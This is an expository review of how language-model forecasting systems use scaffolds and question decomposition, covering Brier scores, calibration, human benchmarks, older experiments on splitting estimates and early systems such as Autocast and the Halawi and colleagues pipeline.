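# Decomposition and Scaffolding in Language-Model Forecasting Systems

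## Forecasting questions, Brier scores and the parts of a forecasting system

A language-model forecasting system is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to estimate the probability of a future event. Researchers have built these systems since 2023, mainly for judgmental forecasting, which deals with questions about elections, court rulings, rocket launches or wars, where most of the evidence is text and there is too little past data for a statistical model. Most systems also include a scaffold, which is everything the builders add to the model to get a forecast: prompts, a search tool, smaller questions, repeated runs, a rule for combining the results and sometimes a statistical correction at the end.

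Some scaffolds use decomposition, which means answering a question by answering smaller questions and combining the answers. The alternative is a holistic forecast, a single judgment that gives one probability for the whole question. Anyone who uses an AI model as a judge, for instance to grade another model's work, faces the same choice. Some proposals for supervising advanced AI, such as iterated amplification, depend on judgments of parts adding up to a sound judgment of the whole. With forecasts, anyone can check afterwards which method came closer to the truth, because the event either happens or does not, while most verdicts from AI judges allow no such check.

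### One question from start to finish

In the second quarter of 2025, the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a tournament for AI systems that included the question "Will WorldAtlas.com display the Gulf of America before July 1, 2025?" President Trump had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed that January, and forecasters had to judge whether a reference website would adopt the new name. Questions like this usually come with a background paragraph and resolution criteria, which define what counts as a yes. For a 2023 question on whether SpaceX's Starship would achieve liftoff, the criteria required the rocket to leave the launchpad "intact and under its own power" by a deadline specified to the minute.

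*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports five runs on the WorldAtlas question by a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The system uses agentic search, in which the model chooses each query based on earlier results. After each step it writes down a probability, the evidence on both sides and the questions still open. One run began at 0.50 and fell to 0.05 when the first search suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail. It jumped to 0.65 after the model found the executive order and evidence that Google Maps had changed its label. Several more searches found nothing decisive. At the last step the model combined signs that WorldAtlas used static map images, which have to be edited by hand, and submitted 0.28. The other four runs did not identify the static maps and averaged about 0.64. The mean of all five was 0.57, and the question resolved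 No.

An earlier and much-copied design, described in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), has a separate stage for sub-questions, which Murphy's system lacks. The model writes some search queries directly from the question and others after listing sub-questions. For an election, the direct queries find polling data, while the sub-questions also lead to campaign finances and economic indicators. The system then fetches news articles, has a cheaper model rate their relevance from 1 to 6, discards those rated 3 or below, and summarizes the rest. The forecasting model reads the 15 most relevant summaries. In half of the runs it follows written instructions, the best of which have it rephrase the question, list reasons for no and for yes, give an initial probability and check it against base rates (how often such events happen in general).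 The system combines the probabilities from six runs in a trimmed mean, which here halves the weight of the forecast furthest from the median.

Neither system decomposes the forecast itself. In the design of Halawi and colleagues the sub-questions widen the search, but the model does not have to answer them, and each run still ends in one probability for the whole question. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, note that many systems still work this way, with one model reading all the evidence together. A decomposed forecast of the WorldAtlas question might put the chance that the site's owners want the new name at 0.6, and the chance that they would then redraw the map by July at 0.3, and multiply the two to get 0.18. (These numbers are invented.)

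Real designs are looser than that. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had a model write three to five sub-questions, research and forecast each one, and pass the answers to another model for the final probability. This counts as decomposition, although the last step is again a holistic judgment. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a stricter scheme that starts from a base probability and updates it separately for each factor.

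Many scaffolds end with recalibration, a correction to the finished probability, because language models tend to give probabilities too close to 0.5. On 30 November 2023, the last day Kevin McCarthy could have resigned from the US House in time for one question to resolve Yes, the human crowd forecast was 1%, but a run of the system built by Halawi and colleagues still gave 20%. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this with a form of Platt scaling. It converts the probability p into log odds, log(p/(1−p)), multiplies by √3 (about 1.73), and converts back, which pushes every forecast away from 0.5. This would clearly improve the McCarthy forecast, moving it from 0.20 to 0.08. It would worsen the WorldAtlas forecast, moving it from 0.57 to 0.62, because that forecast was already on the wrong side of 0.5.

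| Part of the scaffold | What it does | Is it decomposition? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Supplies the question, background, criteria and date, often with instructions for reasoning | Only if it has the model answer smaller questions first |
| Search | Fetches evidence, through preset queries or agentic search | No |
| Sub-questions | Break the main question into smaller ones | Yes, if their answers feed the forecast; no, if they only steer the search |
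| Repeated runs | Forecast the same question several times | No |
| Aggregation | Combines the runs by mean, median or a further model | No |
| Recalibration | Corrects the final probability by a formula | No |

A system can therefore be elaborate without decomposing anything, and a gain over a bare model may come from any row of the table.

### The Brier score

Nearly all studies grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. On the WorldAtlas question, the mean forecast of 0.57 scored 0.32, and the run that detected the static maps scored 0.08. Studies average the score over all their questions.

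A forecaster cannot improve their expected Brier score by misstating the probability of an event. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) give a short proof in *Foresight Arena*. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero only when p equals q. For an event with a true chance of 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting either 0.9 or 0.5 gives a worse score of 0.25.

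Some newer studies convert the Brier score to a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which higher is better. A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one that always predicts 0.5 gets 50.

### Calibration, discrimination and the base rate

An average Brier score mixes two different skills with a property of the questions. To separate them, researchers sort the forecasts into bins (say, all those near 10%, all those near 20%) and compare each bin with what happened. The score then splits into three terms:

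Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the forecast in a bin and the share of that bin's events that happened. It is zero if events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Discrimination, also called resolution or refinement, is the average squared gap between each bin's share and the overall share. It is large when a forecaster gives high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that do not. Both averages weight each bin by the number of forecasts in it. Base-rate uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the overall share of events that happened. The split is exact when all the forecasts in each bin are equal and approximate otherwise.

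Four imaginary forecasters answer 100 questions, of which 30 resolve Yes. The last three forecasters sort the questions into the same two groups: 60 unlikely events, of which 6 happen, and 40 more likely ones, of which 24 happen. They differ only in the probabilities they assign.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 0.30 every time | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.210 |
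| Says 0.10 and 0.60 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.150 |
| Hedges: says 0.30 and 0.50 | 0.028 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.178 |
| Overconfident: says 0.00 and 0.90 | 0.042 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.192 |

The forecaster who gives the base rate of 0.30 every time is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't separate likely events from unlikely ones. A good enough recalibration would lower the Brier scores of the hedger and the overconfident forecaster to 0.150, but no formula applied afterwards can add the information missing from the base-rate forecasts. That information has to come from better evidence or better reasoning, which sub-questions are supposed to supply.

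Bosse and colleagues report calibration and discrimination for real systems on 1,499 questions. Gemini 3 Pro had an overall Brier score of 0.134, with a calibration error of 0.013 and discrimination of 0.085. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179, with a calibration error of 0.026 and discrimination of 0.054, so discrimination accounted for roughly 70% of the gap between the two models. GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than the larger GPT-5 but scored worse overall because its discrimination was weaker.

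Brier scores from different question sets are not comparable because of the base-rate term. If one event in ten happens, a forecaster who always says 0.10 scores 0.09, which would be outstanding on questions split evenly between yes and no. A fair comparison requires forecasters to answer the same questions, preferably on the same dates.

### The human yardsticks

Researchers compare these systems with several kinds of human forecast, and the meaning of "human-level" depends on which one they use. The weakest benchmark is usually the general public, whose forecasts researchers collect by survey. A crowd forecast combines the predictions of many people on a forecasting platform, most of whom choose the questions they answer. According to Halawi and colleagues, Metaculus takes a median that gives more weight to recent predictions, while Good Judgment Open averages the most recent 40% of each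 forecaster's predictions. A market price comes from people betting money (or, on some sites, play money) on contracts that pay a fixed amount if the event occurs. If a contract that pays $1 costs 70 cents, the market puts the chance at about 70%. Market prices change quickly after news. When Elon Musk announced in June 2025 that the AI model Grok 4 would come out just after 4 July, the implied chance of a release that year jumped to between 95% and 99%.

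The other two yardsticks are groups of selected individuals. Pro forecasters are people with strong records whom Metaculus pays to serve as the human benchmark in its contests with AI systems. Superforecasters are people selected for exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

Alur and colleagues give scores for three of these groups on the same 76 questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The public's median answer scored 0.104, the market price 0.097 and the superforecasters' median answer 0.074. A system could beat the market on such a set and still score much worse than the best humans.

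Some systems receive market prices or crowd forecasts as input, so a good score may be weak evidence of their own forecasting ability. In one experiment on market questions by Alur and colleagues, a language model without search scored 0.116, which improved to 0.103 when it was shown the market price. The price alone scored 0.096, so the model would have done better by copying it.

Except for market prices, these yardsticks are usually group forecasts, which have an arithmetical advantage. For any set of forecasts of one event, the average of the individual Brier scores equals the Brier score of the mean forecast plus the variance of the forecasts. So unless the forecasts are identical, the mean forecast scores better than the individual forecasts do on average, whatever the outcome. The same holds for repeated runs of a model. Murphy's five runs on WorldAtlas scored about 0.36 on average,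 and their mean forecast scored 0.32. The mean forecast does not always beat the best individual forecast, and it did not here. Averaging also does not remove an error that most of the forecasts share, and four of the five runs had overlooked the static maps.

The median has no such guarantee, since it is wrong whenever most of the group is. In practice it often does better than the mean because a few extreme answers hardly move it. In the survey data that Alur and colleagues analyse, with about 49 members of the public per question, the public's median scored 0.145 and its mean 0.159. For superforecasters, with about eight per question, the two scores were nearly equal (0.111 and 0.112). Comparing one run of a model with the median of a human group therefore puts the model at a disadvantage unrelated to how well it reasons.

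### Live and retrospective tests

In a live test the system forecasts questions that have not yet resolved, so the answers cannot leak. ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, is one such test. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, the benchmark gathers new questions every night from prediction markets and from databases of economic and other statistics, and compares AI systems with the public and with superforecasters.

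Testing a system on open markets is slow. Alur and colleagues sampled 250 open markets a night for a week in August 2025, but by 26 August only 64 had closed, too few to distinguish their system's accuracy from that of the market price. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting an advantage of 0.02 in Brier score over the market takes about 350 resolved forecasts, and an advantage of 0.01 takes about four times as many. Many differences between scaffolds are that small.

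A retrospective test avoids the wait by using questions that have already resolved. To hide what came later, the researchers pick a model whose training data end before the questions open, and they restrict its search to articles published before a chosen forecast date. The Starship question opened on 17 April 2023 with a deadline of 30 April, and it resolved Yes on 20 April, when the rocket flew. A question of this type can resolve early only if the answer is yes, so spacing the forecast dates between opening and resolution would reveal the answer. Halawi and colleagues instead spaced them between opening and the official deadline, and dropped any that fell after the question resolved. Date filters on search engines still let some later information through, which makes a system look better than it is.

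A design with frozen evidence lies between the two. Bosse and colleagues collected and stored web research on their questions in October 2025, before the outcomes. When Gemini 3 Pro came out towards the end of the year, they could give it the October research with an October date and compare it fairly with older models. The method suits controlled comparisons of scaffolds because every version can work from the same research, but it cannot test how well a new model would have searched for itself.

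## What was known about splitting forecasts before language models

The idea of splitting a hard forecast into easier ones is much older than language models. In 1968 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa called "divide and conquer" the spirit of decision analysis. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon wrote that they could find little evidence for this advice, and they ran their own experiment. Later experiments have given conflicting results, and simple mathematics shows why they might.

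### Ways to split a question

Many quantities are products of other quantities:

X = A × B × C

Armstrong and colleagues asked students how many pupils dropped out of US high schools in 1969. Half of the students instead estimated the US population, the share of people in school, the share of those who were in high school, and the share of high-school students who dropped out. Multiplying guesses of 200 million, 30%, 25% and 10% would give 1.5 million, while the correct answer was 2.69 million. Other quantities are sums of their parts, such as national sales, which are the total of regional sales.

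For an event that requires several things to happen, the equivalent is a chain of conditional probabilities, where the bar means "given that":

P(X) = P(Y₁) × P(Y₂ | Y₁) × P(Y₃ | Y₁, Y₂)

Suppose a bill has a 0.8 chance of leaving committee, a 0.7 chance of passing the lower house if it does, and a 0.5 chance of passing the upper house after that. Multiplying these gives a 0.28 chance that it passes both houses. This formula is exact as long as the forecast event happens when all the steps happen and never otherwise.

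The law of total probability divides the future into scenarios:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a minister has a 0.6 chance of resigning if an inquiry finds against her and a 0.1 chance otherwise. If the inquiry has a 0.3 chance of finding against her, the probability that she resigns is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.25. Forecasters can forecast quantities the same way, by estimating an average for each scenario, weighting it by the scenario's probability, and adding the results. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) analyses this method.

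A forecaster can also start from a base rate and adjust it for one factor at a time. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, p/(1 − p):

new odds = base odds × L₁ × L₂

Each L is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a piece of evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. If 20% of similar events happen, the base odds are 0.25. Evidence with a ratio of 3 raises them to 0.75, and further evidence with a ratio of 0.5 lowers them to 0.375, a probability of 0.27. The second ratio must be calculated taking the first piece of evidence as given. Otherwise, a rumour repeated by two newspapers would be counted twice. The factor-by-factor scheme in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* is a method of this kind.

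The loosest form uses sub-questions only to gather information:

P(X) = judgment(question, answer 1, answer 2, …)

Before forecasting an election, someone might look up the latest polls, the usual polling error and how often incumbents win, and then estimate a probability. No fixed rule determines the forecast from this information, so a mistake in one piece of it won't necessarily affect the forecast.

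### When a product beats a direct estimate

Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, log X = log A + log B + log C, so the errors in the logarithms also add. If those errors are independent, their variances add, and the standard deviation of the combined error is the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations of the parts.

Suppose a direct estimate of X has a standard deviation of 1.0 in base-10 logarithms, or a factor of ten. If X is split into three parts with a standard deviation of 0.5 each, the combined estimate has a standard deviation of √(3 × 0.25) = 0.87, or a factor of about 7, so splitting helps. With 0.7 for each part, the combined standard deviation is √(3 × 0.49) = 1.21, or a factor of about 16, and splitting hurts even though each part is easier to estimate than X. Splitting into n equally difficult parts helps only if each part's standard deviation is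 less than the direct estimate's divided by √n, which is 0.58 in this example.

If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the sum is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For the three parts at 0.5, a correlation of only 1/6 cancels the whole advantage, and a correlation of 0.5 raises the combined standard deviation to 1.22. Negative correlations help, because the errors offset each other. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) point out in *Judgmental Decomposition* that if two factors are both 20% too high, their product is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). MacGregor also warns, in the handbook chapter *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, that products are especially sensitive to correlated errors.

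A bias that pushes every part in the same direction adds the most error, because its total grows in proportion to the number of parts, while the total from independent errors of equal size grows with the square root of that number.

### Why long chains tend to come out too low

If an event requires five steps, each with a true conditional probability of 0.9, its probability is 0.9⁵ = 0.59. A slightly cautious forecaster who estimates 0.8 for each step gets 0.33, little more than half the correct value, even though no single estimate is far off.

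In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people who multiply probabilities along a chain usually make this kind of mistake. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave 74%. Trump went on to win the nomination. A single miss proves little about a method, since 2% events sometimes happen. The case against chains therefore depends on how common the underlying mistakes are.

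One mistake is to multiply the stages' initial probabilities instead of the probability of passing each stage given that the candidate passed the earlier ones. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that a strong candidate passes each of six stages with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.1. At the outset, the chance of passing any given stage is 0.5, and 0.5⁶ is 1.6%. But anyone who passes the first stage is probably strong, so the chance of passing the second is 0.82, and from the third onward it is close to 0.9. The correct product is 27%. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know the rule find it hard to follow, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs less than experiencing one.

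People also overlook other routes to the outcome. If an event can happen without one of the listed steps, the chain gives the probability of only one path. And people tend to avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so listing more stages can push the product as low as anyone likes. Yudkowsky points out that the markets' 74% required something like 0.9 for one remaining stage and 0.8 for the other, which would have sounded overconfident without a market to support them. The blogger niplav (2024) lists other essays, including one from 2019 by the writer Gwern, that also conclude that multiplying along a chain reliably underestimates the outcome's probability.

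The obvious reply is that the chain formula is a theorem, so sound conditional estimates give a sound product. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman (2016) used this argument to defend his own forecast about cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them), which Yudkowsky had called an "egregious" case. Kaufman had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going well. For example, he thought it unlikely that running a revived mind on a computer would cost too much, because a world that got that far would probably have cheap computing. He conceded that such conditioning is hard, and that an early version of his model had assigned 75% to failure for "other" reasons. But he thought the method good in general, and cited conversion funnels, in which a business estimates the share of people who complete each step towards, say, a purchase. He wrote that these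 estimates do much better than a direct guess at the overall rate, though he gave no figures. In a comment quoted under Yudkowsky's essay, someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament team, recalled that its top forecasters used chains all the time.

Both sides could be right. Each step of a conversion funnel has its own data, while most steps in a forecast about politics or technology depend on judgment, and forecasters can be too cautious at each one. Nobody in the exchange measured the size of this bias in practice. Holistic forecasts may also be biased in the other direction. Tim van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, discusses people's alleged tendency to forget to multiply along a chain of independent events. Ten independent steps, each with a 0.9 probability of success, have only a 35% chance of all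 succeeding, which few people would guess.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that listing alternatives can inflate a probability, just as listing requirements can shrink one. Molly Hickman describes making this mistake in *How Not To Predict The Future* (2024). In September 2022 she forecast whether Xi Jinping would still be general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year. She listed ways he might lose the post, such as death, a coup or retirement, gave each a small probability and calculated the chance that none would happen. This gave him a 72% chance of keeping the post, while the crowd forecast 94%. He kept it, so her Brier score was 0.078 and the crowd's was 0.004. Small errors in each estimate can cause a gap like this. Ten independent threats at 3% each give a 26% chance of losing office, but at 0.5% each the chance is only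 5%.

Hickman also shows how much an estimate can depend on the choice of split. She estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI in two ways. A chain of six conditions gave 16.1%, and a breakdown into motive, means, opportunity and all three coinciding gave 1.7%. The two estimates address nearly the same question but differ almost tenfold. She recommends trying several splits, averaging them with more weight on the more convincing ones, and checking the result against intuition.

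### Experiments with quantities

Armstrong and colleagues randomly assigned 151 Wharton School students to direct or decomposed versions of up to five questions. They scored each answer by its error ratio, the larger of the estimate and the truth divided by the smaller, so 1 is perfect and 10 means a tenfold miss in either direction. Decomposition gave a worse median error ratio than the direct question in only 1 of 13 comparisons, and a significantly better one in 9. It made little difference to estimates of the number of families in the United States, which the students already knew roughly. The largest gains came on a question about how many postcards students had submitted in a radio station's contest, where one group's median error ratio fell from 831 to 148, still a very poor estimate.

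MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that decomposition helps only with quantities that are both very large and very uncertain. They first reanalysed an experiment that MacGregor and two colleagues had published in 1988. Decomposition reduced the typical error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0 on six questions about such quantities, but raised it from 1.8 to 2.3 on five questions with smaller and better-known answers. They then recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and randomly assigned them to direct or decomposed versions of ten new questions.

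| Quantity | Correct answer | Direct error ratio | Decomposed error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area of the US, square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.76 | 10.96 |
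| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Decomposition improved the estimates for five of the six large quantities, though the gains for shoes and trousers were too small to rule out chance. It made the estimates worse for three of the four small quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the median gain on the large quantities as roughly 20-fold, but they get this number by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a median improvement of about 4-fold.

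The failure on Argentine immigrants fits the mathematics above. The decomposed version began with the population of the United States, which the typical participant got wrong by a factor of nearly two. The parts were no easier to estimate than the answer. The middle half of the direct estimates spanned a factor of 10, while the middle half of the decomposed estimates spanned a factor of more than 100. A forecaster with an almanac could have looked up the population and removed that source of error.

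Decomposition prevented many very large errors but did not bring more estimates close to the truth. Across all ten questions, 10.9% of direct estimates and 9.0% of decomposed ones were within 10% of the true value. MacGregor and Armstrong advise testing a question on about 20 people first, and considering decomposition only if the higher estimates have at least seven digits.

*Divide and conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) used a different design, in which people gave full probability distributions for almanac quantities, either directly or by estimating parts. Decomposition did not significantly change the accuracy of their median estimates or their calibration, whether the experimenters or the participants chose the parts. But direct estimates tended to be too low and decomposed ones too high, as one would expect if people mostly overestimated the parts. According to MacGregor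 and Armstrong, the participants considered the parts easier to estimate than the whole, so finding the parts easier is a poor guide to whether splitting will help.

Two further studies dealt with time series, such as monthly sales figures, where the task is to extend a line on a graph. Edmundson (1990), in *Decomposition; a strategy for judgemental forecasting*, gave people a graphical program called GRAFFECT. They judged the trend, then the seasonal pattern, then whatever remained, and the program removed each component from the graph before showing the next. Their forecasts were significantly more accurate than unaided judgment, and also beat exponential smoothing, a standard statistical method. Some of the gain may have come from the program separating and recombining the components for them.

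*Forecasting support systems for the incorporation of event information* (Webby, O'Connor and Edmundson, 2005) studied time series disturbed by special events. People forecast more accurately when an aid had them estimate the effect of each event separately. The researchers had expected the aid to help most when people had the most information to combine, but it did not. This counts against the common explanation that decomposition works by reducing mental overload.

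### The missing tests of single events

None of these experiments tested whether splitting a yes-or-no question about a future event improves the probability, which is what a forecasting platform would want to know. In a 2006 review quoted by niplav, Lawrence and colleagues found surprisingly little research on decomposition over the previous 25 years, and only a few studies with a control group that forecast holistically. They wrote that many proposals rested on "an act of faith" that splitting a judgment must improve it, or on the fact that a split leaves a record others can inspect. They also cited a 1993 warning by Goodwin and Wright that decomposition can reduce accuracy if the smaller judgments are more complex or less familiar than the whole, or so numerous that people tire.

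niplav first published this review as *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, but changed the title to *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* after a reader observed that the evidence against the method was just as weak. niplav also estimated that four forecasters could run a small experiment on yes-or-no questions, with 70 forecasts of 20 minutes each, in under six hours.

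The results for quantities give little reason to expect large gains on questions that ask for a probability. Splitting an estimate helped most when people had no idea how large a number was and were wrong by a factor of 50 or 100. Probabilities leave less room for that kind of error because they cannot exceed 1. If the true chance of an event is 0.3, even the highest possible forecast is only about three times too high. The exception is very rare events, where a forecast can be wrong by a factor of thousands. MacGregor and Armstrong mention tiny probabilities as another kind of extreme value.

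Even the gains in the experiments may not all come from the splitting. One reader of niplav's review objected that people who decompose a question also think about it for longer. The experiments give this some support. MacGregor and Armstrong gave the decomposition group half as many questions as the others because time was short, so people in that group probably spent more time on each. Armstrong and colleagues told everyone in one of their three groups to use the full 15 minutes, whichever version they had. Direct estimates of US tobacco production were off by a median factor of 9 in that group, compared with 18 and 103 in the other two, and the advantage of decomposition was smaller. The groups also differed in the wording and order of the questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

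But extra effort cannot explain the losses. People who worked through the parts of the Argentine immigration question did about ten times worse than people who guessed the answer directly. To separate the effect of decomposition from that of extra effort, an experiment would have to give both groups the same time and information.

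## The first language-model forecasters, 2022 to 2024

Language models made the missing experiments on yes-or-no questions much easier to run, because a program can forecast the same question many times, with and without sub-questions. The researchers who built the first systems instead wanted to know whether a model could forecast at all and how close it could come to a human crowd. They used decomposition mainly to find news articles.

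### Autocast

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) introduced Autocast, a dataset of 6,707 questions from Metaculus and two other forecasting platforms. It also includes the history of the crowd forecast on each question and more than 200 gigabytes of news articles sorted by date. The test questions resolved between mid-2021 and mid-2022, and the models could read only articles published before a question closed or resolved.

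These models were tiny by later standards, and most needed training on past questions to do much better than guessing. The best one on true/false questions, a version of Google's T5 given the ten most relevant news articles, was right 65% of the time, compared with 92% for the crowd. A T5 model of the same size without the articles was right 60% of the time. Making T5 fourteen times larger raised its accuracy by about three percentage points with articles and not at all without them.

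Accuracy is a crude measure because it treats a forecast of 51% the same as one of 99%, and later studies mostly used the Brier score. But the 27-point gap was too large for the choice of measure to explain. Halawi and colleagues reported that the best published accuracy on Autocast had risen only to 68% by early 2024.

### GPT-4 enters a tournament

For *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, Schoenegger and Park (2023) entered OpenAI's GPT-4 in a live Metaculus tournament that ran from July to October 2023 and attracted 843 human participants. GPT-4 answered the tournament's 23 yes-or-no questions, such as whether India would land a rover on the moon and whether the Black Sea grain deal would be revived.

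The scaffold was a single prompt that included the background text from Metaculus and instructed GPT-4 to act as a superforecaster, weigh reasons for and against, and consider base rates. GPT-4 had no search tool and made one forecast per question, which it never updated. For fairness, Schoenegger and Park compared each forecast with the crowd's median from the end of the same day, by which time 37 people had typically forecast.

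GPT-4's Brier score was 0.20 and the crowd's was 0.07. The crowd was closer to the truth on 18 of the 23 questions, even though GPT-4's prompt included the crowd's median for some of them.

Schoenegger and Park also reported that GPT-4 did not do significantly better than someone who answers 50% every time and scores 0.25 (p = 0.23). But with so few questions, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's score runs from about 0.12 to 0.28, so the test could not distinguish a useless forecaster from a fairly good one. When Halawi and colleagues gave the June 2023 version of GPT-4 914 questions, again without search, it scored 0.219, more than four standard errors better than 0.25. The crowd scored 0.149 on the same questions. The larger test therefore showed that GPT-4 was better than a constant 50%, and confirmed that it was far behind the crowd.

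Schoenegger and Park suspected that GPT-4's training as a chatbot had pulled its forecasts towards 50%. Its forecasts were less spread out than the crowd's, but the difference was not statistically significant. Halawi and colleagues later saw the same hedging in their own system, which rarely gave low probabilities.

### How Halawi and colleagues built their system

To improve on bare models, Halawi and colleagues gathered 5,516 yes-or-no questions from five platforms and divided them by date: 3,762 for training, 840 for choosing settings (the validation set), and 914, all published from June 2023 onwards, for the final test. They first gave the test questions to 14 models without search. Most scored close to 0.25 or worse. The best, the November 2023 version of GPT-4, scored 0.208.

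This system uses sub-questions only to guide its search. A query prompt tells the model to list them and "use your sub-questions to help steer the search queries", but the system does not pass the list to the forecasting model.

The researchers compared six query prompts by having a language model rate the relevance of the articles each one found. The top two prompts averaged 3.08 and 3.09 on a six-point scale, while the others scored below 3.04. The system uses both, one with sub-questions and one without, because their queries overlapped little. Nobody measured whether the sub-questions improved the forecasts. Relevance is also an imperfect substitute for usefulness, since an article on campaign finance may look less relevant to an election than another report on the polls but add more information.

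To save money, GPT-3.5 rated the relevance of each article from its title and first 250 words. In a check on 169 articles, this method kept 73% of those that GPT-4 considered relevant after reading the full text, and GPT-4 considered 65% of the kept articles relevant. GPT-3.5 then condensed each remaining article to at most 100 words. Of five wordings of this instruction, the best led to a Brier score of 0.193 on the validation questions and the next best to 0.201.

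They chose the remaining settings by validation score too. The model did best when shown 15 summaries, with the most relevant first, and about as well with 20. The system uses the top three of 15 handwritten reasoning prompts, which scored 0.167, 0.170 and 0.174.

The most original step was fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on selected examples. For each training question, the researchers retrieved two sets of articles and gave each set to GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 under four prompts. This produced 16 forecasts with reasoning per question, or 73,632 in all. The researchers kept only those that had beaten the crowd's forecast.

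That rule alone would have taught the model to be overconfident. If the crowd gave an event a 70% chance and it happened, a forecast of 99% beats the crowd even if nothing justified that certainty. The researchers therefore discarded forecasts more than 0.15 away from the crowd's. They averaged each remaining forecast with the crowd's to produce the training target, so the model also learned partly from the crowd. This left 13,253 examples, and they trained GPT-4 on the latest 6,000. The examples omitted the reasoning instructions, so the model had to learn for itself how to approach each question.

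The final forecast combines three runs of ordinary GPT-4, one for each of the top prompts, with three runs of the fine-tuned model. Combining them helped only a little. On the validation set, single forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.1676, while their mean scored 0.1656 and their trimmed mean 0.1649. The mean's advantage equals the variance of the forecasts, so the six runs typically differed from their mean by only four or five percentage points, and averaging such similar forecasts cancels little error. When a language model read all six and wrote a combined forecast, the score was 0.1691, worse than the average for single forecasts. Later systems had more success with this approach after giving the combining model a search tool.

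### Where the accuracy came from

The full system scored 0.179 on the 914 test questions, compared with 0.149 for the crowd. This closed about half the gap between the best bare model and the crowd. Halawi and colleagues also tested versions with parts removed, and combined each version's forecasts with the crowd's.

| Version | Brier score | Mixed with the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.179 | 0.146 |
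| Fine-tuned GPT-4 only | 0.182 | 0.146 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 only | 0.183 | 0.146 |
| Ordinary GPT-4 only | 0.186 | 0.148 |
| Ordinary GPT-4 without search | 0.206 | 0.150 |
| Best bare model | 0.208 | not reported |
| Crowd alone | 0.149 | – |

News search accounts for 0.020 of the total improvement of 0.029, and fine-tuning for 0.007. Without news, the reasoning prompts and repeated runs together added only about 0.002. GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, came within 0.004 of the full system with fine-tuning and news search. Because the researchers never removed the sub-question prompt by itself, its share of the 0.020 is unknown and could be zero.

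Halawi and colleagues write in their abstract that the system "nears the crowd aggregate". FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools, disputes this wording in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*. It declares a conflict of interest, but its argument is easy to check. Halawi and colleagues describe beating the 50% baseline by just over 0.02 as "a large margin", so by their own standard the system's 0.03 deficit to the crowd is also large.

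The deficit had been much smaller on the validation set, where the combined forecast trailed the crowd by only 0.005. Part of the difference would be expected, because the researchers had tuned the system to those questions and forecast each one on a single date, while the test used up to five dates per question. Some of the validation answers may also have been in GPT-4's training data, since the November 2023 version had data up to April 2023 and the validation questions had all resolved before June 2023.

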